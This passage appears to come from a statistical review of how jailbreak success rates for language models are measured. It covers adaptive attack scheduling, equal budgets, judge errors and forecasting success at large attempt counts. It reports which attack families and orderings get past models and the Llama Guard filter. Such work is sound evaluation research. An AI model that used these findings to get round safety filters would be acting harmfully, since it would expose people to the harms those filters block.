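Suppose one attack family succeeds 2% of the time and another succeeds 20% of the time. If testers split their attempts evenly, the expected pooled success rate is 11%. If they notice that the second family works better and give it 90% of the attempts, the expected pooled rate rises to 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.2%, even though the model and each family's true success rate are unchanged.

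This shift of 7.2 percentage points is much larger than the 1.9 points by which the ten-attempt trial understated the stronger family's success rate, and it goes in the opposite direction. An adaptive campaign can therefore understate the success rate of every family and still produce a higher overall rate than an even split would. A bigger budget doesn't remove the shift, because a good bandit rule eventually gives the strongest family nearly all the attempts, and the pooled rate approaches 20%.

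Attacking two models with the same adaptive rule can give an unfair comparison. The rule responds to results, which depend on the model, so the two models can easily face different mixes of attacks. Suppose two attack families succeed against model C 2% and 20% of the time, while both succeed against model D 15% of the time. An even split of attempts gives a success rate of 11% for C and 15% for D, so C looks safer. A rule that sends 90% of C's attempts to the stronger family raises C's rate to 18.2%, while D's stays at 15% under any split, so D looks safer. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which uses a bandit to choose among attack styles, proposes using the mix of chosen styles to diagnose each model's particular weaknesses.

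The two rankings of C and D are based on different success rates. The even split gives the rate for attackers who use both families equally, and the adaptive campaign gives the rate for an attacker who searches for weaknesses. The second rate is a legitimate quantity to estimate, but it depends on the search rule and budget. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the corresponding quantity for developers who search for the best prompt on a benchmark as the expected score, on fresh questions, of the prompt found with a given search budget. For readers who want rates under a common mix of families instead, testers can publish the successes and attempts for each family. If testers also recorded the probability of each choice, inverse-probability weighting can correct for the rule choosing some attacks more often than others.

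### The strongest attack looks stronger than it is

Campaign reports often single out the most successful attack. Suppose ten attack families all have a true success rate of 10% and testers make 50 attempts with each. The highest observed rate will average about 17% purely by luck, an overestimate statisticians call the winner's curse. With 30 equally good families it will average about 19%, so a laboratory that tries more families will, on average, report a higher top success rate against the same model.

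Real families differ, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best, gives a formula for the part that is not:

$$\text{expected overstatement}=(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ_K is the average maximum of K standard normal variables, about 1.54 for K = 10. An extra term covers errors from selection data that are not fresh. In the example with ten equal families, h² is zero and σ is about 4.2 points, so the overstatement is 6.5 points, close to the exact figure of 6.9. If the families' true rates varied as much as the noise, σ would be 6 points, h² would be one half, and the overstatement would be about 4.6 points.

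The winner's curse can occur even though adaptive sampling biases each family's rate downward. A family's rate may be too low on average over all campaigns, but the best-looking arm differs from run to run, as Nie and colleagues point out, and a family tends to win in the campaigns where chance raised its rate. An adaptive rule reduces the curse by giving the leading family more attempts, which makes its rate less noisy. Testers can get an unbiased estimate by making a fresh set of attempts with the winning family after choosing it. Zhang and colleagues similarly use separate questions for choosing a prompt and for scoring it. In their experiments, the winner's original score could be optimistic enough to change which configuration looked best to deploy.

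### Ordering a fixed library of attacks

Recent experiments show how much the order of attacks can matter on current models. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), published in October, took a library of 30 existing attacks and allowed five attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, stopping at the first success. Four schedulers decided which attacks to try. One ranked them by their past success on a separate set of 50 requests. Another also asked a language model which attacks suited the request at hand. A third used Thompson sampling, starting from the past success rates and updating them after each request, and the fourth combined all three kinds of information. These are the results for GPT-5.2, alone and behind Llama Guard, a model that screens for harmful content:

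| Scheduler | ASR@1, no defence | ASR@5, no defence | ASR@5, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 36.0% | 77.0% | 19.0% |
| Past success and language model | 39.0% | 79.0% | 28.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 43.2% | 77.6% | 25.4% |
| All three combined | 44.0% | 79.8% | 34.6% |

Without a defence, the schedulers have nearly the same ASR@5, but they all started with good information about which attacks tend to work. When the experimenters withheld the past success rates, the first scheduler had to use a random order, and its ASR@5 on GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 19% with the same library, requests and budget.

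An effect of this size can reverse a comparison between models. On Gemma-4-26B, an open model, ASR@5 was 90% with the past-success order and 74% with the random order. GPT-5.2 was more resistant than Gemma when both were tested with the same order. But if one laboratory tested GPT-5.2 with the past-success order and another tested Gemma with the random order, they would publish 77% for GPT-5.2 and 74% for Gemma, and Gemma would look slightly safer.

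Comparisons between defences have the same problem, because a defence changes which attacks work. With Llama Guard in place, the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, and the attack previously ranked seventh became the strongest. A tester who kept to the old order would find that Llama Guard lowered ASR@5 by 58 percentage points, compared with 45 points using the scheduler that combined all three kinds of information.

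When a scheduler learns from earlier requests, its results also depend on their order. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* repeated each test with five different orders. ASR@5 varied by 2 to 8 points under Thompson sampling, depending on the model and defence, and by at most 2 points under the combined scheduler.

### Attackers that learn to write their own attacks

The bandit results assume that each attack family has a fixed chance of success. This assumption fails when the attacker is a language model in training, because it can get better at a family as well as use it more often. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and reported that the variety of attacks tends to collapse.

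Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this in November with three training runs. The attacker earned a reward only for success, and the defender learned to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava converted each attack into a vector representing its meaning and measured variety as the average distance between attacks on the same objective. After 24 updates, variety had fallen by 37% to 39%. Against the original defender, the attackers' first attempts now succeeded on 58% to 85% of objectives, up from at most 4% before training.

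The experiment has a stopping problem of its own. Tava counted an attacker as less varied only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its remaining spread lay below 75% and its attacks stayed effective. None of the six checks after rounds 4 and 8 met this standard, though one missed it by only 0.004. Tava decided to end training after round 12, partly for budget reasons, but only after interim measurements had put all three intervals below 75%. The final checks used new attacks from the same attackers on the same objectives, which Tava acknowledges can make the intervals too optimistic. Attack length also explains part of the decline in spread, which was 28% to 32% when attacks of similar length were compared. The decline in all three runs is good evidence that the attackers became less varied, but the exact percentage is less certain.

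The mix of successful attacks also varied widely between runs with the same plan, starting models and settings. By the last update, attacks framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 79% of successes in one run, 63% in another and 32% in the third. Over all of training, the pooled per-attempt success rates were 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. Only the random seeds differed at the start, although each defender then learned from different attacks.

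The narrowing also occurs when the defender never changes. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a run of the original procedure with one in which the defender stayed fixed and one in which the attacker learned at half speed. After 24 updates, the attacker had lost 45% of its spread in the original run, 48% against the fixed defender and 30% at half speed. Each version was run only once, so the differences between them could be due to chance, but the attacker narrowed in all three. A likely cause is that successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did, so rewarding success also rewarded similarity.

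By the last four updates against the unchanging defender, 80% to 92% of the attacks began with the same four words. A success rate from that stage mostly measures the model's resistance to one pattern of attack. The attacker had largely stopped using other openings, even though attacks with them still succeeded 47% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 60% for attacks with the common opening.

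## Experiments that vary the number and kind of attacks

Most of the reversals described so far came from invented success rates. Experimenters have found similar reversals by testing the same real models with a different number of attempts, different attacks or a different rule for counting a success.

### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of objectives against Llama 2 13B Chat and an older attack on 31%. The new attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings. For each objective, Huang and colleagues drew 8 responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the objective counted as broken if the judge found that response harmful. The older attack searches for a string of characters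 to append to the request. It ran for 500 steps, but only one response to the final string counted.

The 89% is therefore roughly an ASR@392, and the 31% is an ASR@1. An attack that achieves an objective one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of achieving it at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the new attack could have scored higher without being any better per attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would be fairer to judge the older attack on 392 of the 500 strings it tried along the way. Until someone makes that comparison, we can't tell from the two figures which attack is stronger.

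Huang and colleagues also concluded that certain decoding settings make models more vulnerable. But in the rerun on two Llama 2 models, described earlier, more random output helped an attacker who tried many times and, on average, made little difference for one who tried once.

An attack can also look more effective than it is when it gets more attempts than the plain requests it is compared with. In a study of 17 attacks, Chu and colleagues allowed each attack about 50 attempts per objective but sent the plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, with the model's output set to be very random, 83% succeeded at least once, a higher rate than most of the 17 attacks had reached. The comparison is rough because they used a different judge. Many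 of the requests were also fairly harmless. Of ten about political activities, they found only one where a helpful answer would clearly break the provider's policy. The 83% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model can be made to do harm, but it shows how much of an attack's apparent success could come from repetition.

Nguyen and colleagues also repeated plain requests, using 50 from a standard set of harmful requests. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with none of them when asked once. After 100 responses to each, at the software's default randomness, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% by a search for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a Qwen3 model acting as judge. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some of the replies that the phrase search counted as successes were incoherent. But even the lowest figure is far above zero, so a single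 refusal from this model is weak evidence of what a hundredth attempt would bring.

Repetition doesn't account for all of an attack's success. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that sampling 50 responses to each plain request broke 46% of objectives on Llama 3.1 8B, and sampling 1,000 broke 65%. With an optimized string appended to the request, 50 responses broke 84%, so the attack clearly helps when the number of responses is equal. But finding each string took 250 optimization steps, and they estimate that one step uses about as much computation as 92 responses. Each string therefore required as much computation as about 23,000 extra responses. Whether the attack is more efficient than repetition depends on whether the attacker needs to limit responses or computation.

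Chouldechova and colleagues use cases like these to derive two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the ASRs estimate quantities worth comparing. Comparing an ASR@392 with an ASR@1 fails this condition, just as comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another would, and a larger sample would not help. Measurement validity requires that each ASR estimate its intended quantity accurately, so the requests must be harmful and the judge must apply the intended standard.

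"Top-1" ASR is defined differently across papers. In Chu and colleagues' study, it is the share of objectives that at least one version of an attack breaks. In another well-known paper, it is the share that the single best version breaks, which can only be equal or lower. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found a gap between the two in both attack families it examined, because other versions broke objectives that the best one missed. A developer who fixed only the failures found by the best version would have left those objectives vulnerable.

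### Attacks under equal budgets

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, ran 11 attacks against five models. They gave every attack the same limit of 100 attempts per objective and stopped at the first success. Every response from the target counted as an attempt, including refusals and responses an attack needed for its own preparation. Many of the attacks also use a helper model to write prompts, and He and colleagues counted those calls separately.

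On Llama 3.1 8B, a tree-search attack succeeded on 60.5% of 200 objectives within 5 attempts, compared with 43.5% for repeated random variation of the request's text. Within 100 attempts, tree search succeeded on 91.5% and random variation on 96.0%. The gap at 5 attempts is too wide to be explained by the choice of objectives. Random variation led by only nine objectives at 100 attempts, but it also did better on a second set of objectives and when a different helper model wrote the tree search's prompts.

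The same crossing appears in the averages over all five models, here on the second set, which has 100 objectives:

| Attack family | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@30 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Tree search | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Random variation | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Step-by-step refinement | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

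Among the eight attacks that He and colleagues ranked at every budget, step-by-step refinement came last at one attempt, third at five and sixth at a hundred. Automated rewriting ranked first throughout, so a large enough advantage can hold at every budget. But that advantage holds only when the budget is counted in attempts on the target. To break 60% of objectives on Llama 3.1 8B, the rewriting attack needed one attempt per objective and an average of 17.5 helper calls, while step-by-step refinement needed up to 13 attempts and 7.1 helper calls.

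He and colleagues also report the average number of attempts per objective, counting the full 100 when every attempt fails. Tree search on the open model gpt-oss-120b averages 85.7 attempts. The 77.5% of objectives on which it failed account for 77.5 of those 85.7, so a larger budget would raise the average. A later section covers estimators for such censored data. He and colleagues may not have applied the rule everywhere. In a run with the other helper model, tree search failed on 29% of objectives against GPT-4o. Those failures alone should put the average at 29 or more, but the published figure is 18.1. Perhaps some searches ended before using all their attempts.

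*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes adjusting the success rate for the number of attempts. A success on the first attempt scores 1, later successes score less under a quadratic discount, and failures score 0. This separates quick attacks from slow ones with the same ASR, but it combines how often a model breaks with how quickly, so a model that breaks rarely but on the first attempt can get the same score as one that breaks often but only after several attempts.

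The success of multi-turn attacks also depends on the budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five such attacks on four models, first with the original papers' budgets of up to 50 exchanges per objective, then with at most 10 exchanges and no restarts. Under the tighter budget, the change in ASR ranged from a gain of 5 percentage points to a loss of 36. The ASR of an attack that escalates gradually within one conversation hardly changed, while attacks that rely on backtracking or restarting with a new plan lost the most. On GPT-5, the attack that did best with the larger budget fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, behind another that fell only from 71.1% to 65.4%. A tighter budget shouldn't help an attacker, so the 5-point gain, about eight of 159 objectives, roughly indicates how much results vary between runs.

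Giving attacks equal budgets can also change what an attack does. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues on Vicuna, a rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of 50 objectives and a fictional-scenario attack on 32%. The rewriting attack made five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional-scenario attack used a single response. When each attack was limited to five responses, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. But the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from the smaller budget. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once.

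### Models that change places

Developers and regulators usually want to compare models, not attacks. Beyer and colleagues compared two small open models using the optimized-string attack. With one response per objective, the attack succeeded on 20% of 100 objectives for Gemma 3 1B and 37% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama, though that gap of eight objectives could be due to chance. When they optimized the string for a different goal, the attack succeeded more often on Llama even with 50 responses, by 84% to 79%, but the gap had shrunk to 5 points from 23 with one response. In both versions, the single-response test greatly exaggerated Gemma's resistance.

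The results of He and colleagues imply a similar crossing between two sizes of Llama 3.1, although they don't point it out. Random variation broke 96.0% of objectives on the 8B model within 100 attempts and 93.0% on the 70B model, so the larger model looks safer. But the average number of attempts was 27.4 on the 8B model and 23.0 on the 70B model. With unbroken objectives entered as 100, this average is

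$$\text{average attempts}=\sum_{b=0}^{99}\left(1-\mathrm{ASR}@b\right)$$

because an objective uses attempt b + 1 only if it has survived the first b. (ASR@0 is zero.) The 8B model has the larger sum, so at some budget below 100 it must have had the lower ASR. An impatient attacker would have found the 70B model easier to break. The second set of objectives shows the same pattern.

The kind of attack can matter even more than the number of attempts. The table gives ASR@100 for two models on the set of 200 objectives, and ASR@20 for three newer models on the set of 100:

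| Attack family | GPT-4o (100 attempts) | gpt-oss-120b (100) | GPT-5 (20) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (20) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 54.5% | 71.0% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| Tree search | 85.0% | 22.5% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Automated rewriting | 98.5% | 97.0% | 31% | 54% | 21% |

GPT-4o appears more resistant than gpt-oss-120b under random variation and much less resistant under tree search. Both gaps recur on the other set of objectives, where random variation succeeded on 57% of objectives against GPT-4o and 74% against gpt-oss-120b, and tree search succeeded on 87% and 31%. Automated rewriting succeeds on almost all objectives against both models, so its success rate doesn't distinguish them. GPT-4o had the higher success rate in nine of the 11 attacks. A laboratory that used only random variation, which is inexpensive to run because it needs no helper model,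 would therefore have ranked the two models in the opposite order from most of the attacks.

Among the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro looks far safer than GPT-5 under tree search and clearly less safe under automated rewriting. With 100 objectives per model, neither gap is likely to be due to chance. For an attacker who can use all three methods, the relevant figure is the share of objectives that at least one method breaks. The separate rates don't determine this share, because the methods may break the same objectives or different ones. It could be anywhere from 50% to 88% for GPT-5, 54% to 68% for Gemini and 43% to 76% for Claude, so any of the three models could be the safest.

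The name of an attack family does not specify everything that affects an attack's success rate. In *SoK* (2025), a survey that also tests attacks and defences, changing only the helper model in one attack raised its success rate on Qwen3-8B from 27% to 61%. Some apparent advantages of one category of attack over another reversed when the survey left out a single method. In experiments by He and colleagues, changing the helper model raised an evolutionary attack's ASR@100 on Llama 3.1 8B from 29.5% to 66.5%.

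Some changes to the attacks leave the ranking of models mostly intact. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), which ranks models by their security inside software agents, changed the rule for selecting attacks from its collection and found that most of the ranking stayed the same. One variation excluded from each model's score the attacks developed on that model, and another first removed the strongest attacks. These are milder changes than replacing tree search with random variation. In the conversation experiments of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate of the four models under every attack, at both budgets, but its margin depended heavily on the budget. Under the attack that had led with 81.1%, GPT-5's rate was less than 3 points below the next-lowest model's at the generous budget and 17 points below at the tight one.

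Most of the evidence comes from open or older models. Beyer and colleagues tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The results for GPT-5, Gemini and Claude come from 20 attempts on each of 100 objectives. They may partly reflect filters around the models, since Claude's provider explicitly blocked between 15% and 40% of the attempts in some of He and colleagues' tests. These experiments show that reversals happen, including among fairly recent commercial models, but we can't use them to estimate how often two of today's leading models would change places.

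### When the judge decides the ranking

Equal budgets and identical attacks meet only the coherence condition. If the true success rate is α, and the judge detects a share t of real successes and wrongly counts a share f of failures, the expected single-attempt ASR is

$$E[\mathrm{ASR}]=t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. On one model, the judge detects 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes, so the expected ASR is 60%. On the other, those rates are 76% and 16%, so the expected ASR is 46%. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a false ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real reversal from earlier work, in which an attack's ASR was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with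 a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Repeated attempts magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counts one in a hundred failed attempts as a success, independently each time, a model that never yields will have an expected ASR@100 of 63%. This matters for the main *Fair ASR* results because one judge, Llama Guard 4, scored all of them. He and colleagues resampled the objectives 2,000 times to test how much the curves depended on the choice of objectives. The broad patterns held, but resampling can't reveal a judge's errors. Their results for the newer models came from a different judge, GPT-4o. Reversals between attack families therefore appear under two judges, though no experiment here scored the same responses with both.

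Zhang and colleagues checked their results against several judges by counting a success only if three of them agreed. On GPT-5 at the generous budget, the success rate of an attack that asks for slightly more at each turn fell from 71.1% to 12.0%, while that of the gradually escalating attack fell only from 24.1% to 19.0%. The order of the two attacks reversed although the model's responses were the same. With both the tight budget and the three-judge requirement, the attack that originally led on GPT-5 with 81.1% came third with 11.3%.

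### Success on every attempt

Unlike ASR@k, a measure proposed by Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counts an objective as broken only if all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and an objective's chance of breaking on each is p, the two measures are

$$\text{at least one: }1-E\left[(1-p)^k\right]\qquad\text{every one: }E\left[p^k\right]$$

where E is the average over objectives. As k grows, the at-least-one measure rises towards the share of objectives that can ever break, and the every-attempt measure falls towards the share that always break.

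The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose attempts at every objective succeed half the time on one model, while on another they always succeed for half of the objectives and never for the rest. Both models have a single-attempt rate of 50%. With ten attempts per objective, the at-least-one measure is 99.9% for the first model and 50% for the second, while the every-attempt measure is 0.1% for the first and 50% for the second. The at-least-one measure is relevant when an attacker needs a set of dangerous instructions only once, and the every-attempt measure when an attacker wants a prompt that works dependably, for instance to pass on to other people.

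Testers who stop at the first success never learn whether a second attempt would have succeeded, so they cannot compute the every-attempt measure. A campaign designed around ASR@k may therefore leave no record of how reliable its successes were.

In tests of four attacks on five open models, Monteuuis and colleagues found that the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. They had set the judge, a version of Llama Guard, to give somewhat random verdicts. When they removed the randomness, the decline disappeared, so it had come from inconsistent judging and not from changes in the models' answers. For one attack, the ten-verdict rate was 32% with the judge at its most random setting and 86% with a deterministic judge. A low success rate when every attempt must succeed can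 therefore result from an unreliable judge rather than a resistant model.

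## Predicting success at large budgets from small ones

Few testers can run a thousand attempts on every objective, but some attackers can, so a developer who has measured ASR@100 may want to forecast ASR@1,000 or ASR@10,000. In tests, forecasts for up to ten times the measured number of attempts have been fairly accurate. Beyond that, the leading methods disagree because the success rate depends on the hardest objectives, and a small campaign gives the least information about those.

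### Why the curve keeps rising

An objective with success chance p survives k independent attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially. At p = 5%, about 0.6% of objectives would survive 100 attempts. In a set of mixed difficulty, the decline slows because the easy objectives break early and the hard ones remain. After k attempts, most survivors have a p of about 1/k or less. The rise in ASR between 100 and 1,000 attempts therefore depends mainly on how many objectives have success chances between roughly 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

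*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that for many models the gap between the attack success rate and 100% nearly follows a power law, shrinking by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how this pattern can emerge even though each objective's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with attempts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the gap after k attempts shrinks like $k^{-b}$ for large k if and only if the density of per-attempt success chances p is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero. The share of objectives with p below 1/k is then proportional to $k^{-b}$, and these are the objectives most likely to remain unbroken after k attempts.

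The theorem also explains why ASR on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Each of the 159 requests succeeded at least once within the budget, so the set had no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers choose tasks of varied difficulty. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of objectives as well as the model.

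### The SABER model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method called SABER, first posted in January. They assume that success chances across objectives follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density

$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

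where the Beta function B(α, β) makes the total probability equal 1. The parameter α controls the shape near zero, and a small α means many very hard objectives. The share of objectives that survive N attempts is the average of $(1-p)^N$:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@N=\int_0^1(1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

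Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N the last ratio approaches $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

Ten times as many attempts multiply the surviving share by $10^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means that the remaining objectives break sooner. (Feng and colleagues remark at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, but their formula implies the opposite.)

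To estimate α and β, testers make n attempts on each objective and count the successes. They could estimate each p as successes divided by n and fit a Beta curve to the results, but an objective with no success in 100 attempts would then get p = 0. An objective with a true chance of 1 in 200 produces that record 61% of the time. SABER instead uses the probability of s successes in n attempts, averaged over every possible p, which statisticians call the Beta-binomial distribution:

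$$P(s)=\binom{n}{s}\frac{B(s+\alpha,\;n-s+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

The fit picks the α and β that make the observed counts most probable. A row of 100 failures is evidence that p is small, but the fit does not set p to zero.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, October 2025) had proposed the same fit for pass@k, the problem-solving equivalent of ASR@k. It also showed that the fit remains usable when testers direct attempts towards the objectives with the fewest successes.

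The final step avoids β altogether. Dividing the large-N formula for N attempts by the same formula for n attempts cancels the constant and leaves what Feng and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$\mathrm{ASR}@N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose ASR@100 is 40% and α is 0.3. Each tenfold increase in budget multiplies the surviving share, initially 60%, by $10^{-0.3}$, or about one half, so the forecast is 70% for ASR@1,000 and 85% for ASR@10,000.

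The same formula gives the number of attempts needed to reach a target, but that number is much more sensitive to α than the forecast of ASR@1,000 is. Reaching 95% would take about 400,000 attempts per objective with α = 0.3, about 2 million with α = 0.25, and about 120,000 with α = 0.35. Over the same range, the forecast of ASR@1,000 varies only between 66% and 73%.

### How accurate the forecasts are

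Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, in twelve settings that combined three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. In each setting, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random, forecast ASR@1,000 from them and compared the forecast with the true value. They repeated the procedure five times.

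The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline. The version dated 10 February 2026 gives 1.66 in the abstract but 1.25 in the introduction and 1.8 in a passage on different budgets, where the baseline's error is 9.4. The best-supported figure is 1.66 because it matches the average of the twelve published results. The largest single error was 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

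The baseline is weak, though. It takes the observed success rate as its estimate of each p and computes the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. An objective with one success in 100 attempts gets a forecast of over 99.99%, and one with none gets zero. The baseline's forecast of ASR@1,000 is therefore nearly the same as ASR@100, and its 12-point error mostly measures how much ASR rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts. SABER's error of under two points is more informative than the 86% improvement reported in the abstract.

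Kazdan and colleagues made a harder comparison, against the common method of fitting a straight line to the early points on logarithmic axes. Using data with 10,000 attempts per problem on harmful requests, mathematics and programming, they found that the straight line often predicted poorly and sometimes gave success rates above 100%. One reason is that all the points come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. Another is that the slope at small budgets can differ from the slope at large ones. Suppose the surviving share after k attempts is $0.9/k+0.1/k^{0.1}$, as it might be if a few very hard objectives are mixed with many easy ones. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts an ASR@1,000 of 99.5%, but the true value is 94.9%, so about ten times as many objectives survive as predicted.

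Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge a tendency to underestimate, which is the worse kind of error in a safety forecast. The Beta distribution also failed a statistical test of fit in two settings and was marginal in a third. Even where it passed, the test assessed fit across the whole distribution, whereas the forecast depends on the left edge.

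For three of the twelve settings, they also forecast the number of attempts per request needed to reach an ASR of 95%. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. But these forecasts were made from 200 attempts per request, and the furthest target was less than two and a half times that number. The results are therefore little evidence of accuracy at targets like the 400,000 attempts in the example above.

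### Is there a power law at all?

Biroli (September 2026) argued in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent isn't fixed. The paper borrows a model from the physics of glasses, in which a particle must cross a barrier to escape a trap. Each request has a basic barrier to a harmful answer, each random variation of the request adds another barrier of random height, and the chance of success falls exponentially with the total height. Across requests, the chances of success roughly follow a log-normal distribution.

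A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely small values than any Beta distribution. Because fewer objectives are nearly unbreakable, each tenfold increase in attempts breaks a larger fraction of the remaining objectives than the one before. A log-normal curve that passes through the earlier example, with ASR@100 at 40% and a local exponent of 0.3 at that point, reaches about 81% at 1,000 attempts and 98% at 10,000, compared with 70% and 85% for the anchored estimator. Biroli's model would therefore also explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

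Biroli tested the idea on small open models with 400 harmful requests, adding random noise to the model's numerical representation of each request. For Qwen2.5-7B, these are the measured local exponents, meaning the slope of the surviving share on logarithmic axes:

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, Granite Guardian as judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
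| Measured, HarmBench classifier as judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Trap model fitted to HarmBench verdicts | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A Beta distribution doesn't describe these data well, although its local exponent, roughly αN/(N + β), also rises at first. That exponent levels off at α once N is well above β, and in the SABER experiments β was never more than about 16. A Beta distribution with a much larger β could match the measured exponents at 300 and 3,000 attempts, but its exponent at 30 attempts would be only about half the measured value. This holds for both judges.

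Biroli also fitted both models to a grid of up to 100 variations per request and compared their forecasts with separate runs of 10,000 attempts. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the Beta model's forecasts of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, and the trap model's by a factor of 1.04 to 1.07. The trap model still did better when Biroli fitted both models on half of the requests and forecast the other half. But on the smaller Qwen model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

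The trap model's fit used 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of 100 variations), so it was not a forecast from a small budget. By comparison, SABER used 100 attempts. Biroli had also tuned the noise so that a typical request succeeded on 1% to 5% of attempts. The results are good evidence about the shape of the curve for moderately effective attacks on small models, but weaker evidence about models that almost never comply.

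### The late crossover

According to Biroli, Halder and colleagues reported in March 2026 that the power law eventually gives way to a much faster, exponential approach to 100%. Biroli attributes such a crossover to the limited number of objectives. A benchmark's surviving share is an average of finitely many exponentials, one for each objective. Once every objective but the hardest has almost certainly broken, only one exponential remains, whatever the distribution looked like before.

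On the smaller Qwen model, with Granite Guardian as judge, this happened at about 110 attempts, and the local exponent then jumped from about 2 to about 100. Biroli drew random subsets of the requests and found that larger subsets left the predicted curve later, as they should if the explanation is correct. A finite set of objectives is enough to produce a crossover in this experiment, but that doesn't establish what caused the crossover Halder and colleagues saw.

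The choice of judge also affected the result. Biroli read 500 responses without seeing the verdicts and estimated that only 14% of those Granite Guardian had flagged on this model were harmful, compared with 79% for the HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of the 97 responses that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. The apparent success chance of the hardest requests therefore came mostly from Granite Guardian's false alarms, which made up about 1.4% of the responses to those requests. With the stricter judge, the crossover had not occurred after 10,000 attempts.

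A forecast for a large budget can be badly wrong even if the judge rarely errs, because each additional attempt is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed attack for a success. SABER's accuracy figures don't reveal this error, because the same judge scored both the data used to make the forecasts and the results used to check them.

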